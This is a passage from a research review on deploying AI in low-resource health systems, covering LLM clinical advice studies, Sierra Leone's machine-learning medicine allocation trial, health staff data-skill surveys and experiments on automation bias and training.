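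The comparison is rough. These clinicians started from their own plans and asked for advice, rather than reviewing a decision the AI had made. One answer could contain both good and bad advice, and the doctors worked from notes without seeing the patients. Follow-up found that none of the harmful recommendations had led to a bad outcome. Even so, the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on the idea that an LLM is safe because clinicians are free to ignore it.

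Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, cannot fully explain this, because the clinicians ignored most of the good advice. Another reason may be that the harmful advice often matched what they already planned, so they could follow it without changing anything. An audit of the answers that the doctors had flagged as major safety concerns found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes.

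Local staff do not always know local guidelines better than an LLM. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, gave 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses to Kenyan doctors and five LLMs. Experienced family physicians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. For agreement with guidelines, the doctors scored 2.86 out of 5 and the LLMs between 4.25 and 4.72. For attention to local culture and resources, the doctors scored 4.33 and the best model 4.86.

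More than half of those doctors had under a year's experience, but they are typical of the doctors who supervise nurses in Kenya's public clinics. They also worked from written cases, so they could not examine a patient or check the medicine cupboard. Staff are more likely to contribute a particular fact, such as which drug ran out yesterday, than better general knowledge of Kenyan medicine.

How well an LLM works in a local language depends on the model. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLMs with local doctors and nurses in Rwanda on questions from community health workers. Four of the models scored on average 0.15 points out of 5 lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, but still higher than the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron, gave unusable answers in Kinyarwanda, which tests in English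 would not have revealed. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) reports that the results of a general safety test in twelve South Asian languages agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. A ministry therefore has to test an LLM in each language that patients and staff will use.

Rutunda and colleagues also estimated the cost of having experts check every answer. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question per working day, checking would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the study's fee per assessment. That cost alone would make selective review necessary.

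### Sierra Leone's old spreadsheet and its replacement

The best-documented case of managers reviewing AI recommendations nationwide comes from Sierra Leone, which provides free medicines to pregnant women and young children. The National Medical Supplies Agency distributes them every quarter, mostly from donations that vary greatly in size.

From mid-2022 the agency used a complex Excel tool that forecast each clinic's needs from its average consumption over the past three months. The agency divided the stock among the districts, which divided it among their clinics. District managers often changed the tool's figures considerably because they thought these did not match what clinics needed. They had good grounds for distrust. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines in Sierra Leone via Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues; preprint of a paper published in *Nature* in April 2026)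 also found the forecasts inaccurate. About 42% of clinics' requests went unfulfilled, according to CHIBE's *AI tool helps get needed medicine throughout Sierra Leone*.

A three-month average of packs handed out underestimates need when a clinic has been undersupplied. If a clinic needs 90 packs a month but receives only 30, it can hand out no more than 30. The average is then 30, and the clinic gets too little again.

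Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania worked with the agency and the health ministry on a replacement. Each quarter it works as follows:

1. It takes each clinic's monthly consumption and stock from DHIS2. It discards records that do not add up, as well as months in which the clinic ran out, because consumption in those months understates demand.
2. It forecasts demand with a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. There are only about 28 reliable observations for each product at each clinic, so the model learns from all clinics together.
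3. Where a clinic's records are poor, it pulls the forecast towards an estimate based on how many women and children live nearby, which comes from census and satellite data. This matters because gaps in records are most common in poorer areas.
4. It gives extra weight in training to clinics that are likely to run short, since a forecasting error there does more damage than one at a well-stocked clinic.
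5. It simulates many possible levels of demand and finds the division of stock that leaves the least demand unmet on average.

A clinic's unmet demand for a product is its demand minus its existing stock and the delivery, or zero if those cover the demand. The system adds this up across all clinics. Policymakers chose the goal of reducing this total, which counts ten patients turned away in a remote village the same as ten in the capital, where they may have a pharmacy nearby.

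### What the trial found

In the second quarter of 2023, the government used the system in five of 16 districts, chosen at random. These five districts had 312 of the 1,058 health facilities in the analysis. The researchers held two training sessions and kept the format of the old spreadsheet. Agency and district managers reviewed the recommendations before the agency finalised them, and district managers could override them.

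The researchers then compared the recommended quantities with the managers' allocation documents and the warehouse invoices. Compliance ranged from 89% in Pujehun to 100% in Tonkolili. Recorded consumption of the allocated products was 19% higher than the researchers estimate it would have been without the system. They made this estimate by weighting the other 11 districts so that their combined earlier consumption followed a similar path. Random selection makes the result more credible, but with only five districts using the system, a local event in one or two could noticeably affect it.

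For the three districts with more than 95% compliance, the preprint reports a larger increase of 36%. Chung and colleagues attribute the lower compliance in the other two districts to problems with logistics and communication rather than considered overrides, so the larger increase is not evidence that managers did harm whenever they departed from the recommendations. The 36% is also probably too high, because they credit the whole gain to the three most compliant districts, although the other two followed about nine-tenths of the recommendations and probably benefited as well.

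Consumption is a proxy for access to medicine. The records show how much medicine clinics handed out, but not how many patients they turned away or how many recovered, and a well-stocked clinic may give each patient more. Clinics ran out of products less often, but the drop was too small to rule out chance.

The later, published figures are the ones to use where they differ from the preprint's, which they do in two places. The preprint reported 3.7 million women and children reached, while *Data from: Improving access to essential medicines via decision-aware machine learning* (2026), the data record for the *Nature* paper, gives about 2 million. The reported rise in consumption at clinics that had previously run short was 44% in the preprint and 32% in the published version.

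The researchers also report that the system costs $30 a month in server fees and needs "no additional workforce". This covers running the system but excludes building it and getting people to use it. Two professors, a doctoral student and four research assistants worked on it. The project grew out of an earlier collaboration with Macro-Eyes, a health AI company that was also a partner in Chung, Bastani and colleagues' *Decision-Aware Learning for Global Health Supply Chains*. Penn Today reports that the student, Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung, spent weeks in Freetown training officials individually. A ministry that wants to copy the system should also budget for development and training.

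### Earned trust or a formality?

The government extended the system to the whole country in the third quarter of 2023, and every district reported full compliance. One explanation is that managers had come to trust the system because its forecasts were better than the old tool's, its format was familiar, and officials had helped shape its design. Managers had readily changed the old tool's figures, so they did not habitually accept whatever a computer produced.

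But 11 of the 16 districts were using the system for the first time that quarter. Their managers may have trusted it because of what they had heard from colleagues or the agency, but they had no results of their own to judge it by.

The size of the task also suggests that review may have become a formality. With about 45 regularly distributed products and more than 1,000 facilities, a full quarterly plan has nearly 48,000 figures, or about 3,000 for an average district. If local facts justified changing one figure in a hundred, the average manager would have made about 30 changes. At least one manager almost certainly knew of a closed clinic or a departed nurse. Chung told Penn Today that officials had worried about being held responsible if something went wrong. Such officials may feel safer following the system than overruling it.

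Districts could also have reported full compliance because managers asked for corrections before the agency finalised the plan, and the districts then followed the final version. In that case, people would have changed the system's recommendations, but the compliance reports would not show it. In the five-district trial, the researchers measured departures from the system's own output, but for the national rollout the preprint gives only the districts' reports.

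The trial is good evidence that the government was right to prefer the new system to the spreadsheet, but not that managers would catch a serious mistake. If the managers change nothing, *c* and *f* are both zero, and accuracy after review equals the AI's accuracy. That may be better than heavy-handed review of a good system, but the agency should not then count the managers as a safeguard.

A small check before the next delivery could show which explanation is right. An official could phone each of the 16 district managers and ask whether 20 randomly chosen clinics in the district are open, staffed and reachable. If the final plan then sends a normal delivery to a clinic the manager described as closed, the review did not work. *Sierra Leone Begins Nationwide Distribution of Free Healthcare Medicines* (Kamuskay, 2026) reports that the government began another nationwide distribution in November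 2026.

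## Which of these skills do government health staff have now?

Nobody seems to have tested health ministry staff on reviewing AI outputs. However, for more than 20 years, researchers have tested some of the skills this requires, such as calculating a rate, reading a trend and noticing a figure that makes no sense. They mostly use a set of tools called PRISM (Performance of Routine Information System Management).

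### How the tests work

In PRISM's staff questionnaire, people first rate from 0 to 100 how confident they are that they can do tasks such as calculating a percentage, plotting data by month and using data to find gaps in a service. They then take a pencil-and-paper test of similar tasks. In the version for newborn health, they calculate rates for an invented scenario, draw a chart by hand, read a graph and recommend what to do based on it. Observers use a separate tool to check whether staff can produce a report or a chart in DHIS2.

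MEASURE Evaluation's *PRISM OBAT* (2018) is a questionnaire with one part for everyone, one for district and higher offices, and two for health facilities. It has no separate part for ministries, so a ministry statistician answers the same questions as a district officer.

Many surveys rely on self-ratings instead of testing staff. In Ethiopia's Harari region, *Utilization of routine health data and its determinants among healthcare workers* asked staff to rate their competence from 0 to 10 and classed those above the median as strong. This method classes roughly half of the staff as strong regardless of how much they know.

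In an earlier PRISM survey in South Africa, 161 health information staff rated their confidence at 69% on average, but only 22% of them scored above half on the test. The first figure is an average rating and the second is a share of people, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but together they show why the test matters.

Confidence can also move in the opposite direction from skill. *Evaluation of the Performance of Routine Information System Management (PRISM) framework* (Hotchkiss, Aqil and colleagues, 2010) compared surveys of 110 Ugandan health facilities in 2004 and 2007. Average confidence fell from 70% to 60%, while the average score for using results rose from 3% to 22%. The two surveys reached different people, so the staff may not have improved. But a ministry that asked only about confidence would have concluded that skills had fallen.

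### What 313 people could do on paper

The most detailed recent evidence comes from IMPULSE, a study of newborn and stillbirth data in the Central African Republic, Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda. Between November 2022 and July 2024, its researchers visited 95 health facilities and 56 mostly district-level data offices. *Users' capabilities related to the electronic RHIS for newborn and stillbirth indicators* (Mouhamadou, Cora and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of paper tests that 313 people took. The table shows the tasks with the highest and lowest scores.

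| Country | People tested | Data offices: best task | Data offices: worst task | Facilities: best task | Facilities: worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | 20 | 42.9% | 14.3% | 51.3% | 3.8% |
| Ethiopia | 98 | 90.5% | 14.3% | 46.8% | 5.8% |
| Tanzania | 81 | 82.8% | 27.6% | 55.8% | 5.8% |
| Uganda | 114 | 97.8% | 47.8% | 71.4% | 7.7% |

In all four countries, staff at the data offices scored lowest or joint lowest on giving guidance based on an interpretation of the data. The contrast was clearest in Ethiopia, where they scored 90.5% on calculating a percentage of pregnant women but 14.3% on giving guidance. This matters for AI because a reviewer usually has to decide how to respond to a figure. If referrals fall, for example, she has to decide whether to phone a clinic, suspend the software or do nothing.

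Facility staff had trouble with simpler tasks. In Tanzania they scored 5.8% on calculating the newborn death rate among boys, and in Uganda 7.7% on extracting information from a graph. In three of the four countries they did best at listing problems with data quality, though they still scored only between 47% and 56%. This relative strength is encouraging because many of the errors in an AI system's data begin in clinics.

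Uganda's data offices did much better than the others, scoring above 80% on everything except two problem-solving tasks. Within countries, staff at regional offices and larger hospitals were generally better at operating the software than those at lower levels, but they had no clear advantage on the paper test. In the Central African Republic, facility staff had the weakest software skills of the four countries, but they tended to underestimate how difficult the software was and saw little need to improve it.

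Some of the worst results with the software had causes outside the staff's control. Hardly anyone could produce a map, for example, because none of the four countries had entered the facilities' coordinates in DHIS2. District offices in the Central African Republic had only just received the software. The paper test avoids these problems, but only 20 people in the Central African Republic took it, so the country's figures are rough.

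The researchers also did not choose the sites at random. They favoured hospitals with many births and left out places that were unsafe to reach because of conflict or bad roads. Staff at small rural clinics, where governments hope AI will help most, may well have weaker skills than the table suggests.

### District offices and the ministry

Two 2026 papers give more detail on Ethiopia and Uganda, using data the IMPULSE teams collected in 2022 and 2023. The Ethiopian paper, *Stillbirth and newborn data quality and use*, compares confidence with tested skill at three levels. Each range in the table covers several tasks.

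| Level | Confidence | Tested skill |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Health (two people) | 88–95% | 5 to 12 points below confidence on three kinds of task |
| Regional and district offices | 84–98% | 37–74% |
| Health facilities | 72–81% | 16–40% |

The gaps between confidence and test scores are hard to interpret because someone who rates her ability at 90 out of 100 isn't predicting a score of 90%, and a harder test would have produced bigger gaps. Comparing staff at different levels is more reliable because it doesn't treat ratings as predicted scores. Facility staff scored roughly half as well as regional and district office staff but were only a little less confident. A ministry therefore can't find its weak points by asking people whether they feel able to check an AI system.

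The ministry's gaps were small for calculating indicators, presenting and interpreting data, and using data. But it scored 58% on knowledge of data-quality checks, far below even the lowest of its confidence ratings. Regional and district offices scored 46% and facilities 36%. Checking data quality is probably the most useful of these skills for reviewing AI outputs, and it was a weak point at every level.

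Two people are too few to represent a ministry's staff. Even if the researchers had picked them at random and both had passed a task, the 95% confidence interval for the share of staff who could pass it would run from about 16% to 100%.

The Ugandan paper of the same name, *Stillbirth and newborn data quality and use*, also had only two respondents from the ministry. Its evidence on districts is much better because it covered 20 district offices. Between 85% and 95% of their staff could do the main analysis and charting tasks in the software. At health facilities, tested skills ranged from 20% to 61%, and confidence exceeded skill by up to 48 percentage points.

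Even in Uganda's strong districts, only 67% of district staff and 47% of facility staff could calculate coverage, the share of people needing a service who receive it. This calculation requires choosing the correct denominator, such as all births in the district instead of births in clinics. People who review AI outputs face the same difficulty with sensitivity and positive predictive value, which differ only in their denominators.

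### Why analysis falls to a few people

In Kenya, health records and information officers do much of the work, entering clinics' data in DHIS2 and often analysing it too. Oware, Omondi and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived accuracy and utilisation of DHIS2 data for health decision making*, interviewed 89 people in 15 counties, including 50 from county health management and health departments. A primary health coordinator told them that "we have very few people who know how to use DHIS". The coordinator said managers could look at the data but mostly relied on records officers to turn it into tables and graphs.

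Part of this dependence comes from a lack of access, not a lack of skill. Another coordinator had not finished her chart of patients who had dropped out of care, because she had no login and had to wait for the records officer to send the figures. Read-only access would cost almost nothing, and although it would not teach her to interpret the chart, she has little chance to learn without it.

There are also too few records officers. Oware and colleagues cite an older study of 22 Kenyan facilities that had filled only 47% of the recommended records-officer posts. One of the 15 counties had a large backlog of unprocessed data, and in another, health workers without proper training both treated patients and kept the records. In Malawi, *Characterising the performance measurement and management system* found that most facilities had no qualified data officer, so clinicians, security guards and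 ground workers handled the data. A nurse there said that some patients never get into the register on busy days. These workers would be the first to check an AI system's inputs, and many of them already work full-time in another role.

The Kenyan interviews also show that knowing a district does not make someone a good judge of its data. One reproductive health coordinator doubted a figure for HPV vaccination because the county had won a trophy for its vaccination work. The doubt may have been justified, but testing it required comparing the figure with the clinics' registers.

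The problem in Ghana's national health bodies is instead that senior officials rarely ask for difficult analysis. For *Low use of data analytics for health sector priority-setting in Ghana*, Dankwa, Wambura and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people from the health ministry, its main service agency, international organisations and a university. Interviewees said that analysis consists mostly of counts, averages and proportions. They also said that decision makers understand more advanced results poorly, highly skilled analysts are scarce and staff turnover is high.

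One of them explained how these problems reinforce each other. Because officials seldom ask for advanced analysis, staff have little reason to learn it, and statisticians with doctorates have little reason to join. This suggests that a ministry could hire an excellent analyst to validate its AI but lose her if nobody above her understands or acts on her results. The interviewee recommended building demand for analysis as well as training staff.

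Dankwa and colleagues did not test anyone's skills, and interviews with eight senior people cannot show how common the problem is. Their claim about decision makers rests on two of those interviews. But other evidence points in the same general direction. *Barriers and facilitators to the implementation of integrated disease surveillance and response*, a systematic review covering Africa, also found that staff lacked skills in data management and analysis.

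### Staff numbers, pay and turnover

A ministry planning to check AI would want to know how many statisticians, data engineers and system administrators it has, but there seem to be no published counts that can be compared between countries. This is partly because governments report poorly on staff who don't treat patients, as *State of the health workforce in the WHO African Region* acknowledges. In Namibia, researchers have only recently set out to trace health information staffing and skills since 2012, and only in one region, according to *A protocol for an assessment of the health information system*.

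The nearest substitute is the number of epidemiologists, who study how disease spreads and usually have statistical training. Sub-Saharan Africa has about three to five per million people, roughly a third of the recommended number, according to *Strengthening Outbreak Detection in Africa to Achieve the 7-1-7 Global Framework*. At that rate, a country of 15 million would have 45 to 75 epidemiologists for all its outbreaks, surveys and disease programmes. Some could learn to validate AI, but few would have time. Their number also doesn't show how many staff can repair a database.

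Information on pay is just as general. The WHO Regional Committee for Africa's *Status of public health and emergency workforce in Africa* (2025) reports that health workers leave for richer countries and other industries because of low wages, short-term contracts and poor career prospects. It gives no figures for data or computing staff. These staff may be even harder to keep than nurses, since banks and phone companies also need people who can run databases, but that is a guess.

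Raising salaries would not be easy either. One person Dankwa and colleagues interviewed estimated that pay already takes up about 70% of Ghana's health funds, leaving 30% for the activities of more than 23 agencies.

Ethiopia and Zimbabwe both report high turnover among staff trained to use digital health systems, as *Digital health interventions in strengthening primary healthcare systems in Sub-Saharan Africa* describes, though without a rate. An invented rate shows why turnover matters so much to a small team. Suppose that an analyst has a one-in-four chance of leaving each year and that the ministry cannot replace her. The chance that she is still there after three years is 0.75³, or 42%. With two analysts, the chance that at least one remains is

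1 − (1 − 0.42)² = 66%.

Even this assumes that the two leave independently. If the same donor pays both, as foreign donors did for some DHIS2 teams before the 2025 cuts, the ministry could lose both in a week.

Governments do little to prepare replacements. Mariani, Abathun and colleagues (2025), in *Organisational and management factors and related end-users’ perspectives*, looked for the relevant documents at IMPULSE's data offices. Between 83% and 100% of the offices in each country had someone designated to review data quality. But no more than 43% in any country had a training schedule, and no more than 41% had a report on staff training needs. The designated reviewers may therefore lack the skills to do the job.

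### What the scores predict about AI review

Low scores on these tests are good evidence that staff could not validate an AI system. Positive predictive value is calculated by simple division, much like a newborn death rate, and someone who cannot read a graph will struggle with a control chart. The tests may exaggerate the problem slightly because staff had to calculate by hand, whereas at work they could use a spreadsheet. But they would still have to choose the denominator and decide what to do about the result, and they were weak at those tasks too.

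High scores are less informative. Uganda's district office staff can handle routine data well, but PRISM's tasks do not cover thresholds, confidence intervals, leakage or drift. Skill at one task is also a poor guide to skill at another. In Hotchkiss and colleagues' 2007 data, the correlation between calculating and using results was 0.29, which means that differences in calculating skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in scores for using results. The true link is probably stronger, because short tests are imprecise and this lowers the correlation. Even so, an officer who calculates rates correctly may not notice when an AI system goes wrong.

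The scores are least useful for predicting whether staff can question a single recommendation. That takes clinical judgement and local knowledge, which PRISM does not measure, and staff with poor scores may have plenty of both. Of the 99 people whose jobs the Ethiopian paper lists, 42 worked on or ran clinical wards. A ministry should not exclude staff from AI oversight because of poor arithmetic, but it should not ask those staff to estimate the system's error rate either.

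Average scores can also mislead because a ministry needs only a few very good people to validate a system centrally, and it might have them even if its average is very low. But checking local data and recommendations takes someone competent in every district. If only one district office in seven has a person who can turn a chart into sound advice, the other six have nobody to do this checking.

There is almost no evidence for predicting how skilled government health staff are at data engineering and system maintenance. IMPULSE's researchers watched people use DHIS2 but did not ask anyone to repair a failed data transfer, install an update or restore a backup. Counting government staff would not completely fill this gap, because contractors may do this work, as they did for Kenya's patient records.

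A ministry could learn more about its own staff from a day of practical tests than from any of these studies. It could give its analysts 1,000 X-ray scores with the matching laboratory results and ask them to calculate the sensitivity at a particular threshold. District officers could review ten medicine forecasts and try to find the two that rely on months when clinics sent no reports. A system administrator could try to restore last week's backup on a spare computer. The ministry should then count how many people succeeded at each task, and treat any skill that only one person has as one it may soon lose.

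## Does training help staff catch AI errors?

A course can teach ministry staff to calculate a rate or read a chart, but someone who can do both may still accept wrong advice from an AI system, as even specialists do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

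### What feeds automation bias

The radiologists' results are an example of automation bias, which leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, such as an order for too little malaria medicine. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. For example, a nurse might send a coughing patient home because the software did not flag the X-ray.

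Both mistakes are more likely when an AI system has performed well. In Dratsch's experiment, the first ten ratings shown to the radiologists were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the rest. Clinic staff have the same reason to trust an AI system that has been right for months.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier experiments, reports that people monitor a machine less well when other tasks compete for their attention, and that this affects experts as well as beginners. The evidence on time limits alone is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, notes that earlier results conflict and that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. The effort needed to check an output probably matters more than time pressure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes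 harder to verify. A nurse can count a child's breaths again in a minute, but a district officer who doubts a population estimate may need a week to check it.

LLMs add another difficulty because their wrong diagnoses read as smoothly as their right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent wording increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. The evidence on citations is better. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer questions alone, then showed them an LLM's answer with its sources. The doctors judged whether the sources supported the LLM's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

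In cases where the doctor was right and the LLM was wrong, doctors kept their own answer 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of the sources supported the LLM, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors already persuaded by the LLM's answer may have judged its sources more favourably, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a ministry should not assume that an assistant is safe because it shows its sources.

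Unclear responsibility is the least studied of these causes. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva registration of a Pakistani trial lists diffusion of responsibility among the likely contributors to automation bias, along with time pressure and fatigue. Diffusion of responsibility means that each person assumes someone else has checked. For example, a clinic nurse may accept a delivery figure because the district approved it, while the district approved it because it expected the nurse to complain if it were wrong. Adding a second reviewer does not necessarily solve this, because experiments have found automation bias in teams too.

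### Three trials in Pakistan

The three most relevant trials of trained health workers come from a group led from the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS). Each gave doctors six written cases, and graders awarded points for more than the final diagnosis. In the planted-error trial, for example, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) lists points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that support or oppose each one, and sensible next steps.

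*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested whether access to an LLM improves doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 60 doctors to work with GPT-4o and ordinary medical resources, or with the ordinary resources alone. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to recognise the AI's mistakes. Of the 58 who finished, those with the LLM averaged 71.4% and the others 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 points after statistical adjustment. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

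The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so on average the doctors failed to use some of its good advice. But LUMS reports that doctors beat the AI in 31% of cases. The lead researcher, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, said those cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed.

Comparing the Pakistani trial with an American one does not show how much of the large benefit came from the course. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found almost no benefit in the American trial. The 50 doctors scored 76% with an LLM and 74% without one, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and one proposed explanation was that they had too little practice in prompting. But they also had much less room to improve, because doctors without an LLM scored only 43% in Pakistan.

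*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them could consult error-free advice from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the six cases. Both groups had AI, so the trial measured the harm from the errors, not the effect of using AI. Some summaries wrongly describe the comparison group as having no AI.

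The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. The doctors given flawed advice also named the best diagnosis less often, by an adjusted 18.3 points.

The average loss of 14 points across six cases understates the harm in the three cases that contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the loss in each was about 28 points. The doctors were also free to ignore ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of them consulted it. If the errors did not affect the others, those who consulted it lost roughly 28 ÷ 0.7 = 40 points in a flawed case. This rough estimate suggests that the doctors were still very vulnerable to AI errors after 20 hours of training.

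Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried to warn doctors while they worked. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June, describes 72 doctors with AI training who could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases. The advice again contained serious errors in three of them. Half the doctors also saw a warning display that showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

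Under the registered plan, three LLMs each rate their confidence in the advice, and the colour of the light depends on how their average rating compares with ChatGPT's test accuracy. The light is red if the average is below that accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the accuracy were 85%, for example, an average of 80% would give red and an average of 90% would give orange. One of the three LLMs was GPT-5.1, which also gave the advice. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

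Doctors who saw the display scored 7.6 points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from trivial to very useful. The trial did not test the light and the accuracy figure separately, so the effect can only be attributed to the display as a whole. The result is also an average over all six cases, so it does not show how much of the gain came from catching errors, or whether a red light sometimes made doctors reject good advice.

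| Doctors | Group of interest | Comparison group | Difference in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | Could use an LLM | No LLM | 27.5 points higher | 22.8 to 32.2 |
| 44 | LLM advice with errors in three of six cases | Error-free LLM advice | 14.0 points lower | 8.3 to 19.7 |
| 72 | Flawed LLM advice with a warning display | Flawed LLM advice alone | 7.6 points higher | 1.4 to 13.9 |

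### Nobody in these trials was untrained

Together, the trials are good evidence that trained doctors reason much better with an LLM than without one, that they still follow many of its mistakes, and that a well-timed warning helps. The trials do not show how much the training helped, because every doctor in them had been trained. It is unclear whether untrained doctors would have lost 14 points to the planted errors or 30.

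The two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT, and the trial of the warning display had no group with error-free advice, so comparing 7.6 with 14 does not show that the display recovers about half of the harm. For a similar reason, it is unknown whether the doctors with flawed advice would have done better with no AI at all.

Comparing trained and untrained doctors would take a larger trial than the planted-error trial, which had 44 doctors and a standard error of about 2.9 points. If a new trial repeated that experiment with 44 trained doctors and 44 untrained ones, the difference between the two results would have a standard error of 2.9 × √2 = 4.1 points. Even if training cut the loss from 14 points to 7, the trial would probably not detect the difference. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 240 doctors. A large funder could afford that, but it is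 more doctors than all three Pakistani trials enrolled together.

A doctor reading a written case in a trial has all the relevant facts on the page and knows that researchers are assessing her. An official reviewing a drug forecast or a budget has to find out which facts are missing. Errors may also be rarer in practice. Half of the flawed-advice cases in Pakistan contained a serious error, whereas a good system might make one in every 50 recommendations. Staff who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one, so they may miss a larger share than the doctors did. But an absurd forecast may be easier to spot than a plausible misdiagnosis. The trials did not test officials, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

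### Being warned and being caught out

Two experiments outside health care did compare people with different training, and they suggest what a useful course should contain.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated assistant raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the assistant could fail. Half of them also saw it fail during training, when it raised no alarm for two of ten faults.

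In the test that followed, the assistant worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures. When the assistant missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well, presumably because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first miss.

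At the end, the assistant gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of all the students followed it. Practice with silent failures had not helped them with this different kind of error. In an earlier experiment by the same group, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but were no more watchful when the assistant was silent. A course therefore has to include each kind of error that staff should catch.

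The students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had typically looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. A checklist of what to look at might therefore help, but it would not be enough, because a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading that could have disproved it. They needed to know what the readings would look like if the diagnosis was wrong.

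With only 23 students in the analysis, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap at the first silent failure is too large to be chance. The result also qualifies the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Instructions alone helped little here, but experiencing a failure helped much more, though only with failures of the same kind.

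*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop on how LLMs work and fail. Two days after the workshop, all 116 solved science problems with an LLM. Some of the suggested prompts left out important information and tended to produce poor answers. When pupils used one of these prompts, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for those who had not.

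The workshop did not rehearse the science problems, so the pupils carried a habit over to a new task. But the school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, and the researchers had to exclude 27 workshop pupils who missed the test. Two days is also a short period over which to test whether pupils remember something. The pupils' ratings of their own AI knowledge were a poor guide to how they behaved, and the same is true of health staff who rate their own data skills. A ministry should therefore judge a course by what people do with a faulty output, not by a satisfaction form.

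### What data courses have achieved

Health ministries have much more experience with courses in data and computer skills. Staff need these skills to check advice, though the courses don't teach them to resist wrong advice.

| Place | Staff tested | Course | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ejisu-Juaben, Ghana | 141 health staff | Three days for teams from each facility, then coaching for the rest of the year | 20% to 36% on three skills | 82% to 84% |
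| Ilala, Tanzania | District health managers | Workshop with exercises on DHIS2 data | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Kinondoni, Tanzania | District health managers | The same workshop | 74.0% | 89.1% |
| Four districts of Sierra Leone | 139 immunisation officers | Four days, with monthly coaching afterwards | 8 officers scored high or very high | 103 officers |

Boadu, Agyei-Baffour and Edusei (2019) report the Ghanaian results in *Using Quality Improvement Process to Enhance Health Staff Confidence and Competence*. They tested staff with the PRISM paper test in 2012, trained at least two people from each facility for three days in January 2013, and then supported them through phone calls, visits and meetings where the teams compared progress. By early 2014, the average score for using data had risen from 20.4% to 82.8%. Confidence rose much less, from 65% to 80%, so staff ended up judging their own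 ability fairly accurately.

A gain of about 60 points would be extraordinary, and there are reasons to doubt its size. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in the district could have contributed. Staff had also seen the test before. The scores for using data also varied surprisingly little, with a standard deviation of only 5.5 points before the course and 6.8 after it. This means that nearly everyone scored close to 20% before the course and close to 83% after it. Nurses, doctors and records officers rarely perform so alike, and their confidence ratings in the same survey varied far more. The course probably helped, but another ministry should not expect a gain of 60 points.

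*Improving disease surveillance data analysis, interpretation, and use at the district level* (Mremi, Sindato and colleagues, 2022) reports that workshop participants' scores in Tanzania rose by 37.6% in Ilala and 20.4% in Kinondoni. These are relative increases, equal to 24.8 and 15.1 percentage points. Participants answered the same questions before and after the workshop, so part of the gain may come from remembering them.

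In the training exercises, participants extracted several years of their own districts' data from DHIS2 and compared what had happened with the national guidelines. They found that facilities had reported viral haemorrhagic fevers, a group of dangerous infections that includes Ebola, for five years without any investigation or response. Some of those reports may have been data-entry errors, but somebody should have checked. An invented dataset could have taught the same calculation, but it would not have revealed these unexamined reports.

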